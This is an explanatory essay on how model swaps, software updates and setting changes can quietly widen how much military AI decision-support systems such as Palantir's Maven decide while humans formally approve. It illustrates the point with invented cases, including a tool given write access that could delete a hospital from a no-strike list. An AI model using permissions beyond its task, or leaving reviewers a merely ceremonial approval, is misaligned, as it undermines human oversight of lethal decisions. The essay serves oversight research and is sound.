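# How software updates and model swaps can change what military AI controls

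## What it means for an update to change a military AI system's authority

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, plan operations and draft paperwork. Most of these systems are software, and their makers keep changing them long after delivery. Many changes only fix faults or add speed, but others alter how much of a decision the software makes and how much it leaves to its users. Such a change may require no new equipment or written rules.

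In 2026 the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to organise intelligence and pick out possible targets, got new AI models while it stayed in daily use. Maven, developed by the software company Palantir, ran Claude, a general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic. In *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, people familiar with the work said that analysts called up satellite imagery and drone footage in Maven, and that the data then went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to drop Anthropic, which had refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

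By September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was telling reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, he also said users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT a lot better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told a television interviewer in October that the replacement had already happened, with no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

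For a Maven user, then, the platform, the job and the official position that humans make the targeting decisions stayed the same, but a different model prepared the material. The model may not have been all that changed, however. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, a Reuters story from March, cited a source who expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of Maven because many of its workflows depended on Claude. The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April, without publishing it. The date of the swap is uncertain too, because the BBC's sources said Claude was in use until about the end of September, including in operations against Iran. Michael's account is consistent with this only if the late use was outside Maven, which the sources did not specify. More important, none of these accounts shows that the new models changed how much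 Maven decides.

### Formal and effective authority

*Formal authority* is what rules, permissions and doctrine allow a system to do and require a human to approve. *Effective authority* is the share of outcomes that the system's output determines in practice.

In a hypothetical case, a tool ranks 300 buildings by how likely each is to be a military site and displays the top 20. An officer must approve each of these before it goes further. With the old model, the officer opens the imagery for every building on the list and rejects eight. The new model adds a fluent paragraph of reasons under each entry, and the officer opens the imagery less often and rejects one. The tool's effective authority has probably grown, even though its formal authority is the same, since it still recommends and the officer still approves.

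The officer's approval of 19 buildings under the new model probably means that the tool has gained authority, but the new model might simply be better. If the officer checks as hard as before and would have chosen the same 19 without help, the tool has decided little that a person would have decided differently. The approval rate would be the same if the officer were checking less carefully, so measuring effective authority requires more than counting approvals. Under both models, the ranking alone excluded 280 buildings, which never reached the screen for anyone to approve or reject. A new model may exclude a different 280.

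Effective authority can also shrink if officers who distrust a new model go back to doing the work by hand. An increase is not bad in itself, since a more accurate tool may deserve more reliance. Oversight depends on whether anybody knew about the change and decided to accept it.

The distinction matters most for a *decision-support system* such as Maven, meaning software that recommends, ranks or drafts while a human formally decides. US policy treats this separately from an *autonomous weapon system*, which is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A decision-support system can stay outside that second category indefinitely while the human's role shrinks. In the interview that Stan reported, Sankar rejected the idea that AI picks the targets and described targeting as a process. He also said that preparing 1,000 strikes for a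 single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That is a little over 14 seconds per strike. Sankar has a product to sell, he was describing planning and not final approval, and other people may well review the result. Still, if his figures are roughly right, most of the judgement that went into those two weeks now either happens inside the software or doesn't happen.

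### The layers of a fielded system

The AI in a system such as Maven is a stack of layers rather than a single part, and each layer affects what the person at the end of the stack gets to decide.

The bottom layer consists of models, which are large files of learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Maven uses several kinds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, computer-vision algorithms trained on millions of labelled images detect and classify objects, and the screen then shows yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Language models such as Claude read and write text. Replacing the language model does not change the yellow boxes, so the effect of changing "the model" depends on which model is meant.

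The instructions above the models, usually called prompts, are standing text sent to a language model with each request. They specify the task, the form of the output, and what to leave out. The tools and permissions determine which databases the model can search and which other programs it can start. Thresholds are the numbers at which the software acts, such as the confidence score a vision model must reach before a box appears. The interface determines what the operator sees, in what order, and which fields are already filled in. Maven's interface includes an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", which proposes the weapons platform and munition for each target. The last component is human approval, where somebody has to agree.

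The changes in the table are illustrations, not reported events. Each of them is possible with the same hardware and the same published doctrine.

| Layer | A possible change | How effective authority could widen |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Another company's language model writes the target summaries | Officers find the summaries more convincing and check fewer of them |
| Instructions | The prompt asks for one recommended option where it used to ask for three | The commander no longer sees the alternatives |
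| Tools and permissions | The software may send a request for drone coverage that it could previously only draft | A step that waited for a person now runs unless someone stops it |
| Thresholds | Boxes appear at 70% confidence where they used to need 90% | More candidates reach the same number of reviewers, who have less time for each |
| Interface | A button approves a whole list at once | One click settles many cases |
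| Human approval | The screen asks for one confirmation where it used to ask for two | A second look disappears from practice |

The permissions row differs from the rest because permissions are part of formal authority. Editing that setting widens what the system *may* do, and the only written trace may be a line in a configuration file. Human approval is a mixed case because orders and doctrine contain the rule that a person must agree, but software implements the approval step. Changing the rule normally produces a document, but a developer can make the step quicker or easier to skip without changing the rule.

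Hardware sets some limits on what an update can change. A larger model may need more computing power than a vehicle or a forward headquarters can carry, and connecting a new sensor or weapon requires physical work. If a platform runs in a data centre, its operators would not see an upgrade to its computing power.

### Four terms for how the software changes

A *software update* is a new version of the code that runs in or around a fielded system. A *configuration change* alters a setting, threshold, prompt, permission or data file without changing the code. A *model swap* replaces the AI model inside a system with another version or another company's model and leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

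Real changes rarely fit just one of these types. Maven's move off Claude was a model swap, but if the Reuters source was right about the rebuilding, it also involved configuration changes (new prompts) and software updates. Other swaps can be as simple as choosing from a menu. Sankar said that users who build AI applications pick the models those applications run on. He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Different applications within Maven may therefore use different models.

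*Continuous delivery* is a way of releasing software changes in small, frequent, largely automated steps instead of rare large versions. Developers can fix faults sooner and undo each step more easily. But it can make oversight harder, because a reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one may find every difference trivial, even as the system moves further from the version originally approved. To guard against this, reviewers need a *baseline*, a written record of what the system controlled before the changes began.

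Model swaps are likely to become routine because the Pentagon now wants them to be easy. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, because the leading model changes every month and perhaps every week.

### Where frontier models now sit in US forces

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and said that generative models were already in use inside Maven and other data platforms (CDAO, 2025). By May 2026, eight companies had agreed to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI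 deal with the Pentagon* (2026). The eight included OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, but not Anthropic.

Maven is the oldest and most consequential place these models run. It began in 2017 as a project to apply machine learning to drone footage and grew into a command-and-control platform that draws on more than 150 data sources. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that it become a programme of record, with a permanent line in the defence budget, by the end of September. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that officials credit Maven with helping them identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran. An agreement of 1 October opened it to every Marine Corps command. The previous licence had covered selected units on one secret network. Maven's uses have also spread, and in September Cameron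 Stanley, who heads the CDAO, listed logistics, force readiness and budgeting data among them (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*).

GenAI.mil is a much broader and more ordinary system, a portal where defence staff use commercial chatbots for office work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, approved for sensitive but unclassified information (MeriTalk, *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*). In September a senior official said more than 2 million people had used the portal in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

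It is less clear how much GenAI.mil can do by itself. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that the platform had more than 100,000 custom AI agents by July. An agent is software that carries out a task in several steps on a user's behalf. But one official told Vincent in September that they could not build agents there or connect the tool to an inbox. The word "agent" may cover anything from a saved set of instructions to a program that acts, and the system's authority depends mostly on which it is.

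Agent Network, announced on 25 June 2026, is a project to use AI agents for battle management. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the CDAO leads the project, working with three regional commands. The agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. The CDAO's online project list describes the range as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, described testing and operational evaluation as still to come. It is uncertain how far fielding had progressed by December 2026.

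At the launch of Agent Network, the Pentagon said in a press release quoted by Defense One (2026) that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. An official used nearly the same words about the department's AI technologies in general in a statement to Bloomberg, whose story NDTV carried. There is no public evidence here that the assurance is false, but it concerns only formal authority. It does not cover how many possibilities the agents discard before a commander sees any, how often commanders take the first option listed, or whether changing the underlying model affects either figure. An update could change both figures substantially without making the assurance false.

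### The claim at issue

Outside observers of military AI usually watch doctrine, hardware, budgets and organisation. The claim is that a system's authority can expand without a change in any of them.

The usual signs of a change in authority moved a good deal in Maven's case during 2026, but they reflected other things. The programme-of-record decision and the Marine Corps licence showed how widely Maven was spreading, not how much it decides for each user. In November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, but ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that this left the status of the office's existing programmes unchanged. The model swap, which could have changed what operators decide, became public mainly because the Pentagon and the supplier were fighting in court.

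That publicity is evidence against a simple account in which such changes go unseen. But it is a poor guide to ordinary practice, because a routine move from one version of a supplier's model to the next involves no lawsuit or public dispute with a former contractor. The claim therefore depends on routine changes, and it fails if they reliably leave records, inside or outside the programme, from which someone could work out that the system now decides more than it did.

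## Recording what the system controls before the change

Reviewers have to write the baseline before the update arrives, because the old version may not run anywhere afterwards and operators' memories of it are a weak substitute. Part of the baseline describes the system's design: the states it can be in, the data and programs it can reach, and what happens when no one responds to it. The rest describes how the system is used, with counts and timings from ordinary working days.

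In a hypothetical example, a tool reads reports about buildings that may have a military use and recommends whether a drone should look at each building. An officer must approve each recommendation before it takes effect.

### States, permissions and defaults

The baseline starts with a table of operating states and of what moves the system between them.

| State | What the software does | What starts it | What ends it |
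|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | Nothing | The officer logs out | The officer logs in |
| Drafting | Reads reports and drafts proposals | The officer logs in | The officer approves a proposal or logs out |
| Sending | Passes the request to the drone unit | The officer's approval | The drone unit's system confirms receipt |
| Fallback | Drafts proposals with an older, smaller model | The main model takes more than 10 seconds to answer | The main model answers again |

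The system enters the fallback state automatically. A slow server is enough to switch the officer to a different model's output, probably at the busiest hour, and the officer won't know unless the screen shows it. Such transitions are easy to leave out of the table because nobody triggers them by hand. The table may also need a row for handing control back to a person. On an experimental manipulator arm at MIT in the late 1970s, engineers made takeover a separate state because the operator's controls and the remote arm could be in different positions at that moment. An officer who takes back a half-sorted queue of reports has a similar problem.

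The next part of the baseline is the list of tools and permissions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, treats authority as specific to each action, so an actor may be allowed to propose something but not to execute it. The list therefore needs a line for every action. "Has access to the drone-tasking system" is too vague, since it could mean drafting a request, sending one or cancelling another unit's. The safest source is the live configuration and the software's actual login rights, because a manual may be out of date. The framework also treats changing an authorisation rule as an action that somebody must have authority over, so the baseline should name everyone who can edit the permissions, including the supplier's engineers.

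The third item is what happens if the human does nothing. A proposal may wait, lapse, go to another officer or take effect. A timer that sends the request after ten minutes of silence turns the officer's approval into a veto, and a developer can add such a timer with a line in a settings file. Disagreeing can also take more effort than agreeing. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two workplaces. In one, staff can question the machine's recommendations and a manager decides on them. In the other, the same recommendations become default assignments that employees must justify overriding. If a rejection takes a written reason and an approval takes one click, the baseline should include that difference.

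### What levels of automation leave out

Engineers already have a shorthand for much of this. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-level scale of automation, which *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated and extended. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the human. Decision-support systems are in the middle of the scale. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the option before the computer carries it out. Engineering guidance also came to include such scales, as in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard.

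The 2000 version also separates four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage gets its own level. This helps in writing a baseline because a tool can do nearly all the analysis while a person still approves every action, and a single number would not show that.

However, a level describes how one case passes between the computer and the person. It does not depend on how many cases there are or whether the person looked at them. A tool that makes proposals for approval is at level 5 whether it makes 20 a day or 20,000. Parasuraman and colleagues recognised that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, but they were writing for designers who had to choose which functions to automate and how far. Someone checking a fielded system after an update needs a quantity that changes when the system is used differently.

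### Measured use

Three figures make up most of the baseline: proposals per day, time per approval, and the share of proposals that officers accept unchanged. They are not very informative alone. Two hundred proposals a day is a fifth of the work if 1,000 reports arrive and almost all of it if 210 do, so the baseline also needs the number of reports, and it needs the reviewers' total hours as well. An average of six minutes per approval can include many approvals that took 20 seconds, so it helps to record the full distribution of times and to separate quiet days from busy ones.

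The raw logs are worth keeping along with the averages, because an update can change what the software counts as a proposal or when it starts timing. The old and new averages would then no longer measure the same thing. The logs should also include reports for which the tool proposed nothing, and record who, if anyone, dealt with them.

These figures still don't show who decided. For that, the most useful tool comes from economics.

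### A model of who really decides

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a boss, the principal, who has the formal right to choose a project, and a subordinate, the agent, who recommends one. Both investigate the options. With probability *E* the principal learns which project suits her best, and she picks it whatever the agent recommended. With probability *e* the agent learns which project suits him best, and he recommends it. If he has a recommendation and she has learned nothing, she approves it, because a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. The agent then has what the two economists call real authority, which corresponds to effective authority. The probability of this is:

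real authority of the agent = (1 − *E*) × *e*

*E* varies in the model because investigating takes the principal time and effort. Suppose her preferred project is worth *B* to her, and the agent's preferred project is worth a fraction α of that on average. She keeps investigating until the effort of becoming a little more certain equals (1 − α*e*)*B*. That amount shrinks when the agent's proposals suit her better (a higher α) or when he has proposals more often (a higher *e*), so a sensible principal checks a better agent less. She also checks each agent less when she supervises many of them or when delay does more harm. If the decision is urgent and she trusts the agent enough, she approves without checking.

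This part of the analogy applies well to officers and software. A better model raises α, an update that covers more kinds of report raises *e*, and a surge of reports overloads the reviewers. Each gives officers a reason to look less closely, even if the rules stay the same and they aren't lazy.

The analogy fails because software lacks the subordinate's motive. In the model, the subordinate works harder when the boss interferes less, since he is more likely to get his way, and his extra initiative partly makes up for her loss of control. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when it is overloaded, because an overloaded boss can't stifle her staff. But developers set the software's *e* through thresholds, prompts and data, and it doesn't rise when reviewers are busy, so overloading the officers brings none of that benefit.

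It also fails when the agent is ignorant. In the model, an agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends inaction, but a language model can write a confident proposal from thin evidence. For software, *e* therefore has to mean how often the tool proposes, which may be well above how often it has good grounds. The principal in the model approves without a view of her own only because the agent's choice is, on average, no worse for her than doing nothing. An officer in that position ought to reject if a wrong approval could kill the wrong people. The formula fits only where unsure officers tend to approve, and finding out whether they do requires experiments on how people rely on automation.

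The hardest problem is that the principal in the model does her own research, while an officer may know nothing about a building except what is in the tool's summary. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* points out that an actor that controls which evidence and alternatives people see can shape a decision without any right to approve it. A case should count towards *E* only if the officer could judge the proposal against something the tool did not select.

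*E* is difficult to measure, and Aghion and Tirole left the problem largely open. They suggested using questionnaires and counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warned that the count needs correcting because subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. Similarly, if developers tune software on past rejections, operators can end up overruling it less often because it no longer shows them the disputed cases.

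One way to estimate *E* is to compare how often reviewers would disagree with the tool and how often they overrule it in ordinary work. To measure the first rate, reviewers decide a random sample of cases from the source material without seeing the tool's proposals. The second rate comes from the logs. If reviewers disagree with 5% of proposals in the blind sample but overrule only 3% in ordinary work, *E* is roughly 3 divided by 5, or 0.6. This assumes that reviewers who form their own view always act on it, and that they are as careful in the sample as they would be in a real check.

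### A worked example with 1,000 cases

The numbers in this example are invented. The building tool's unit receives 1,000 reports a day and has 20 reviewer-hours a day to check proposals. Before an update, the tool makes proposals on 200 of these reports, and other staff deal with the remaining 800 by hand. After the update, it makes proposals on all 1,000, and its error rate falls from 5% of proposals to 2%.

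| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per day | 200 (*e* = 0.2) | 1,000 (*e* = 1) |
| Time for each | 6 minutes | 72 seconds |
| Share on which reviewers form their own view (*E*) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Real authority, (1 − *E*) × *e* | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong proposals that reviewers stop | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong proposals that take effect | 4 | 16 |
| Proposals accepted | 97% | 99.6% |

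The tool used to settle 80 cases a day and now settles 800, but it has stayed at level 5 of the automation scale. The supplier could truthfully advertise a model that makes fewer than half as many errors per proposal, even though four times as many errors would get through. Anyone who watched only the acceptance rate would have seen it rise by less than three percentage points. The 72 seconds is not extreme, since the planning rate claimed by Palantir's technology chief works out at about 14 seconds per strike.

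The tool's authority rose tenfold because coverage grew fivefold and the share of proposals that nobody independently checked doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8. Anyone with the logs can confirm the growth in coverage, but the doubling is based on a guess that *E* falls to 0.2 when reviewers have a fifth of the time. *E* might stay at 0.6 if the new version gathers the source material so well that reviewers can check a proposal as well in 72 seconds as they used to in six minutes. The tool's authority would then be 0.40, and 8 wrong proposals would take effect. To keep authority at 0.08, reviewers would have to form their own view on 92% of cases. If *E* does fall to 0.2, the error rate would have to fall to 0.5% for only 4 wrong proposals to take effect.

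The example also assumes that errors are equally common among the proposals that reviewers check and the rest. Suppose instead that the tool flags 200 doubtful proposals, and that these contain 15 of the 20 errors. Reviewers could spend six minutes on each of those 200 and approve the other 800 without checking them. They would stop 9 errors, so 11 would take effect instead of 16, even though the tool's authority would rise to 0.88.

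Whether the update did harm depends mostly on how many errors staff made in the other 800 reports, which they handled by hand before the update. If they got 3% wrong, they made 24 errors a day, and the daily total fell from 28 to 16. The total fell only if their error rate was above 1.5%. The rise in the tool's errors from 4 to 16 means that more of the remaining errors come from the tool, but it doesn't prove that the update did harm.

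If nobody had looked at those 800 reports because the old version screened them out, the old tool would already have settled 880 of the 1,000 cases, and the update would have slightly reduced its authority, from 0.88 to 0.80. A baseline that counted only the proposals on the screen would instead show a tenfold increase.

### The objection that a human still approves every case

Someone may object that none of this matters while a human approves every case. On this view, the officer has the authority because she can reject any proposal and is responsible for the result, and how long she takes is up to her. The Pentagon's assurance about Agent Network follows similar reasoning.

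The objection holds for formal authority, which the baseline should record as unchanged, but the approval may no longer be as effective a check. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* sets conditions for a substantive approval: the person must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate. Without them, the approval risks becoming ceremonial, and the person may take the blame for outcomes she could not meaningfully control. The framework concerns scientific work and supplies no military evidence, but its conditions are easy to check against a baseline. For example, an officer with 72 seconds may have a button for requesting more imagery but no time to wait for the image. Adding explanations or confidence scores is not enough to restore the check, since the paper also notes that these have not reliably improved the joint performance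 of people and AI.

A stronger version of the objection is that a well-designed tool lets people judge quickly. That may be true, and the formula allows for it. If officers form an independent view of every case, *E* is 1 and the tool's real authority is zero, however many proposals it makes. But anyone who claims this needs evidence that *E* stayed high, and a log full of approvals isn't that evidence. Staffing gives a rough idea of how much independent judgment to expect. At the old pace of six minutes each, 1,000 proposals would take 100 reviewer-hours a day, five times what the invented unit has, and even with that time its officers would form their own view on only 60% of them.

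## Tracing how software and configuration changes reach a fielded system

A baseline is useful only if the person who keeps it learns when something has changed. In most modern programmes, a new version goes through a *pipeline*, a chain of programs that builds, tests and delivers software with little human handling. Pipelines keep detailed logs, so someone inside the organisation can usually reconstruct what happened to the code. Changes to settings are harder to trace because people can often make them outside the pipeline.

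### From the developer to the unit

Suppose a developer extends the building tool to read intercepted radio messages as well as written reports. The table shows how that change reaches the officers who use the tool. It combines requirements from the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), the Pentagon's current instruction on software, with ordinary engineering practice, so individual programmes will differ.

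| Step | Who can stop the change | Record it leaves | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The engineer who reviews the new code | The edit, its author and a list of components | Settings that live outside the code |
| Automated tests | The pipeline, unless an engineer waives the failed test | Test results | Behaviour that nobody wrote a test for |
| Authorisation to operate | The authorising official | The authorisation, its conditions and the security evidence | How much the tool decides |
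| Release | The programme manager | A version number and release notes | Changes that seemed too small to list |
| Installation | The system's administrator, and sometimes the unit | An installation log | Changes on a supplier's server, which install nothing at the unit |

The radio feature would probably pass the automated tests, because they check for breakage, and a tool that makes three times as many proposals as before isn't broken. When a test fails, an engineer can repair the code or rewrite the test, so a reviewer needs the history of the tests as well as the results.

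A new version can pass the authorisation step without a human examining it. The authorising official is the person who accepts the security risk of running a system on a military network. Traditionally, the official signed after an assessment of the whole system, and a big change meant another assessment. A standing authorisation also covers later releases, as long as the pipeline keeps producing satisfactory security evidence, so the radio feature can reach users without a new signature. The official can still withdraw the authorisation, but only after noticing a reason to do so.

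Whether a unit can put off an installation depends on where the software runs. In a data centre, an administrator replaces the program once and every unit gets the new version at its next login. On a drone, somebody has to load the software onto each aircraft, and a unit can delay that. The instruction includes no right for a unit to refuse or delay an installation. A contract or local order may grant one, so it is worth finding out the name of anyone who could have kept the old version running.

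### The Pentagon's 2026 software instruction

DoW Instruction 8430.01 took effect on 8 September 2026. It applies to nearly all of the department's software, from office subscriptions to code embedded in equipment. Early research and prototypes are exempt until they enter acquisition or operational use.

The services, commands and agencies must run automated pipelines and protect them as critical infrastructure. Under the Department of War instruction, testing, security scanning and deployment become "continuous activities, not final gates", and decisions go to the lowest practical level. This makes changes easier to trace because automated steps leave better records than meetings do, but harder because a senior person may never review and approve the new version.

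The component list and the build record are the most useful of these records for tracing changes. All software on the department's networks must have a machine-readable list of its components and evidence of how the build process put them together. With both, a reviewer can confirm that the fielded program was built from the source code that engineers reviewed, and can compare two versions component by component.

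Programmes also share this evidence. If one software platform has already produced the component lists, build records and security scans, authorising officials elsewhere are to accept them and avoid a second assessment. This makes sense for security, since a component with a known flaw has that flaw wherever it runs. It works less well for effective authority, which depends on how the component is used. A summarising program that does little harm in a logistics office may settle most cases in a targeting cell. The instruction partly allows for this by requiring the shared evidence to list remaining risks, so that people can weigh them before using a component in a critical role. But the listed risks are mainly weaknesses and vulnerabilities in the software, which do not include over-reliance by its users.

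The requirement that comes closest to addressing effective authority concerns AI. For each "AI-enabled capability", the responsible organisation must assess the risks of that particular use, set measurable benchmarks, confirm before deployment that the system meets them, and keep monitoring them during operation. Whether this catches a change in effective authority depends on which benchmarks the organisation picks. In the invented example with 1,000 reports, the new version would have passed any accuracy benchmark that the old one passed, while settling ten times as many cases. A benchmark for the share of proposals that officers check independently would have caught the change. The instruction allows such a benchmark and already requires programmes to collect usage data, which could include approval times.

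Organisations can apply for exceptions through an internal portal, but the instruction does not set out the grounds for granting them. An outsider therefore can't assume that a particular programme follows all of these rules. The instruction is new, so there is little evidence yet of how programmes apply it.

### Whether the record covers the model inside the system

Another Department of War clause requires software teams to keep a record of AI models "used to generate or test software", including their versions and significant datasets. If a programmer uses one company's model to write code for Maven, and another company's model summarises intelligence inside Maven, the clause plainly covers the first model but probably not the second, so the record might not help someone investigating Maven's model swap.

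The surrounding text supports this narrow reading. The clause is in a part headed "AI in Software Development", which opens by discussing AI-assisted programming. The nearby rule on benchmarks refers to a capability "in operation", so the drafters could have referred to running systems in this clause too. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, also presents the clause as one of the procedures for programmers who use AI. The best argument for a wider reading is the clause's stated purpose, which includes the "traceability of AI-driven components". A programme office could reasonably act on the wider reading, but an auditor would struggle to enforce it.

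Other clauses may fill some of the gap. The component list must include third-party components, and the instruction's definition of covered software includes cloud services. Organisations must also keep an inventory of commercial software and subscriptions, with version numbers. A model could appear in the component list or the inventory. However, the glossary defines software as computer programs plus the material needed to produce them, and it is unclear whether that includes a file of learned numbers. An inventory may also list a supplier's service without identifying which version of the model was in use on a given day. None of these clauses requires a record of the prompt or the thresholds.

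A programme could therefore comply fully and still be unable to show which model and instructions produced a particular recommendation. Many programmes probably keep that information anyway, because engineers need it to investigate faults. A reviewer should ask for it directly, because the evidence package may not include it.

### Settings that can widen authority

Changes to five configuration settings deserve particular attention: the confidence threshold, the default action when nobody answers, the permitted area or class of target, the tools the software may use, and the instructions to the model. The changes described here are invented, although one uses a real product.

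Lowering a confidence threshold does not always give software more authority. Suppose a vision model scores 1,000 objects a day and the screen shows only the 100 that score above 90%. If reviewers form their own view on 60 of those, the software decides the other 940 cases. An engineer then lowers the threshold to 70%, and the screen shows 300 objects. If reviewers now have a third of the time for each object and form their own view on only a fifth of them, that is again 60, and the software still decides 940. The system misses fewer objects, but reviewers approve more false alarms without checking them. When the software acts directly on the score, a lower threshold does give it more authority. For example, if a drone's camera turns to follow anything above the threshold, lowering the threshold means the software redirects the camera more often.

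The effect of changing a timer depends on how busy people are. If ten requests arrive together and one officer needs six minutes for each, she can deal with all ten before a two-hour timer lets unanswered requests take effect. If somebody cuts the timer to 20 minutes, she deals with three and the other seven take effect without her. When requests arrive one at a time, the two settings give the same result, so a trial on a quiet day would not show the difference.

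Drones being developed in Ukraine show how the third kind of change could happen. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes targeting software by a company called ZIR that can identify infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans. ZIR is working towards drones that receive a mission before take-off, lose radio contact, and find and attack targets within a set zone. If a unit added minivans to such a drone's list of permitted targets, the model would need no retraining, because it already recognises them. Doubling each side of a square zone would quadruple the area in which the drone could attack. The unit could make either change in a mission file minutes before a flight, without any developer knowing.

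A tool can gain permissions for routine administrative reasons. Suppose a planning tool can read the no-strike list, the register of places that forces must not attack, but duplicate entries keep causing it problems. An administrator gives the tool permission to write to the list so that it can merge the duplicates, an edit that may only replace the word "read" with "write". That permission also lets the tool delete a hospital from the list.

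Instructions to a language model are written in ordinary prose, so changing them can look like routine editing. Suppose officers complain that summaries are too long, and someone adds an instruction to omit reports more than 48 hours old. The summary then leaves out a three-day-old report that a warehouse has become a clinic. The officer reviewing a proposal about that building still approves or rejects it, but doesn't see the report that should have determined the decision.

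One short text file could hold most of these settings. Some programmes store that file with the code and review it the same way. In others, an administrator edits it on the running system, and the only trace is a log entry, if logging is enabled.

### A data file with fewer checks than code

On 19 July 2024, a faulty data file crashed Windows computers running CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon. The incident involved no AI decision, but it is unusually well documented and shows what can go wrong when some types of file are checked less thoroughly than others.

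CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes by which changes reached customers. New code went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, though customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second route was for files listing suspicious behaviour for its security software to look for, which CrowdStrike sent out after an automatic validator had checked them. Customers who stayed behind on code still received these files. According to the trade outlet TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, the files had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews as software updates.

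The fault began in code released in February, which defined 21 input fields for one type of file but supplied values for only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Nobody noticed, because the test files accepted any value in the 21st field and the program never had to read it. The first files that CrowdStrike sent to customers, in March and April, also accepted any value there and worked. One of the files sent on 19 July required a particular value in the 21st field, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The validator had passed the file because it was also written for 21 values.

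CrowdStrike accurately described the file as configuration data, not code, but the file still caused damage. A threshold or target list in a military system likewise deserves scrutiny based on what it can do, not on whether it is called code.

The case also shows that code can contain an untested function for months before a data file switches it on. Military software may include features that the current settings disable, such as the ability to send a request without approval. If someone enabled such a feature through the settings, a reviewer comparing the code before and after would see no difference. It helps to list in the baseline what the installed code could do under other settings.

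Customers noticed the CrowdStrike fault within minutes because their computers stopped working. An update that makes a target list too long would be harder to notice, because the system keeps running normally and users may even prefer the longer list.

### New behaviour on the same hardware

On 24 February 2026, Anduril's uncrewed YFQ-44A aircraft changed its mission software in mid-air. The US Air Force is testing the aircraft as a companion for crewed fighters under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. It flew a set of test tasks with Shield AI's Hivemind software, then switched to Anduril's own Lattice and repeated them before landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

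Mission software works out how to carry out a brief order from a human pilot. The commander of the Air Force's experimental unit called this software "essentially the pilot in the seat". Separate flight software keeps the aircraft stable and safe. The Air Force owns the standard that connects the two. *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) reports that tests on two types of aircraft were showing that mission software can be separated from the airframe. One aim is to update the mission software often without risking basic airworthiness.

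That is good engineering, but it limits what the airworthiness evidence can prove. The evidence concerns whether the aircraft flies safely, so it can remain valid through several changes of mission software. Neither this evidence nor photographs of the aircraft can show whether the new program carries out the same order differently.

The February flight shows how fast an exchange can be, but it is weaker evidence for growth in authority. Both programs did the same test tasks, and nothing in the account suggests that Lattice acted more independently than Hivemind. These were also test aircraft, and the Air Force was not considering Lattice for the programme's first batch. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* reported that a third program flew the other type of aircraft, the YFQ-42A, for more than four hours by carrying out commands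 from an operator on the ground.

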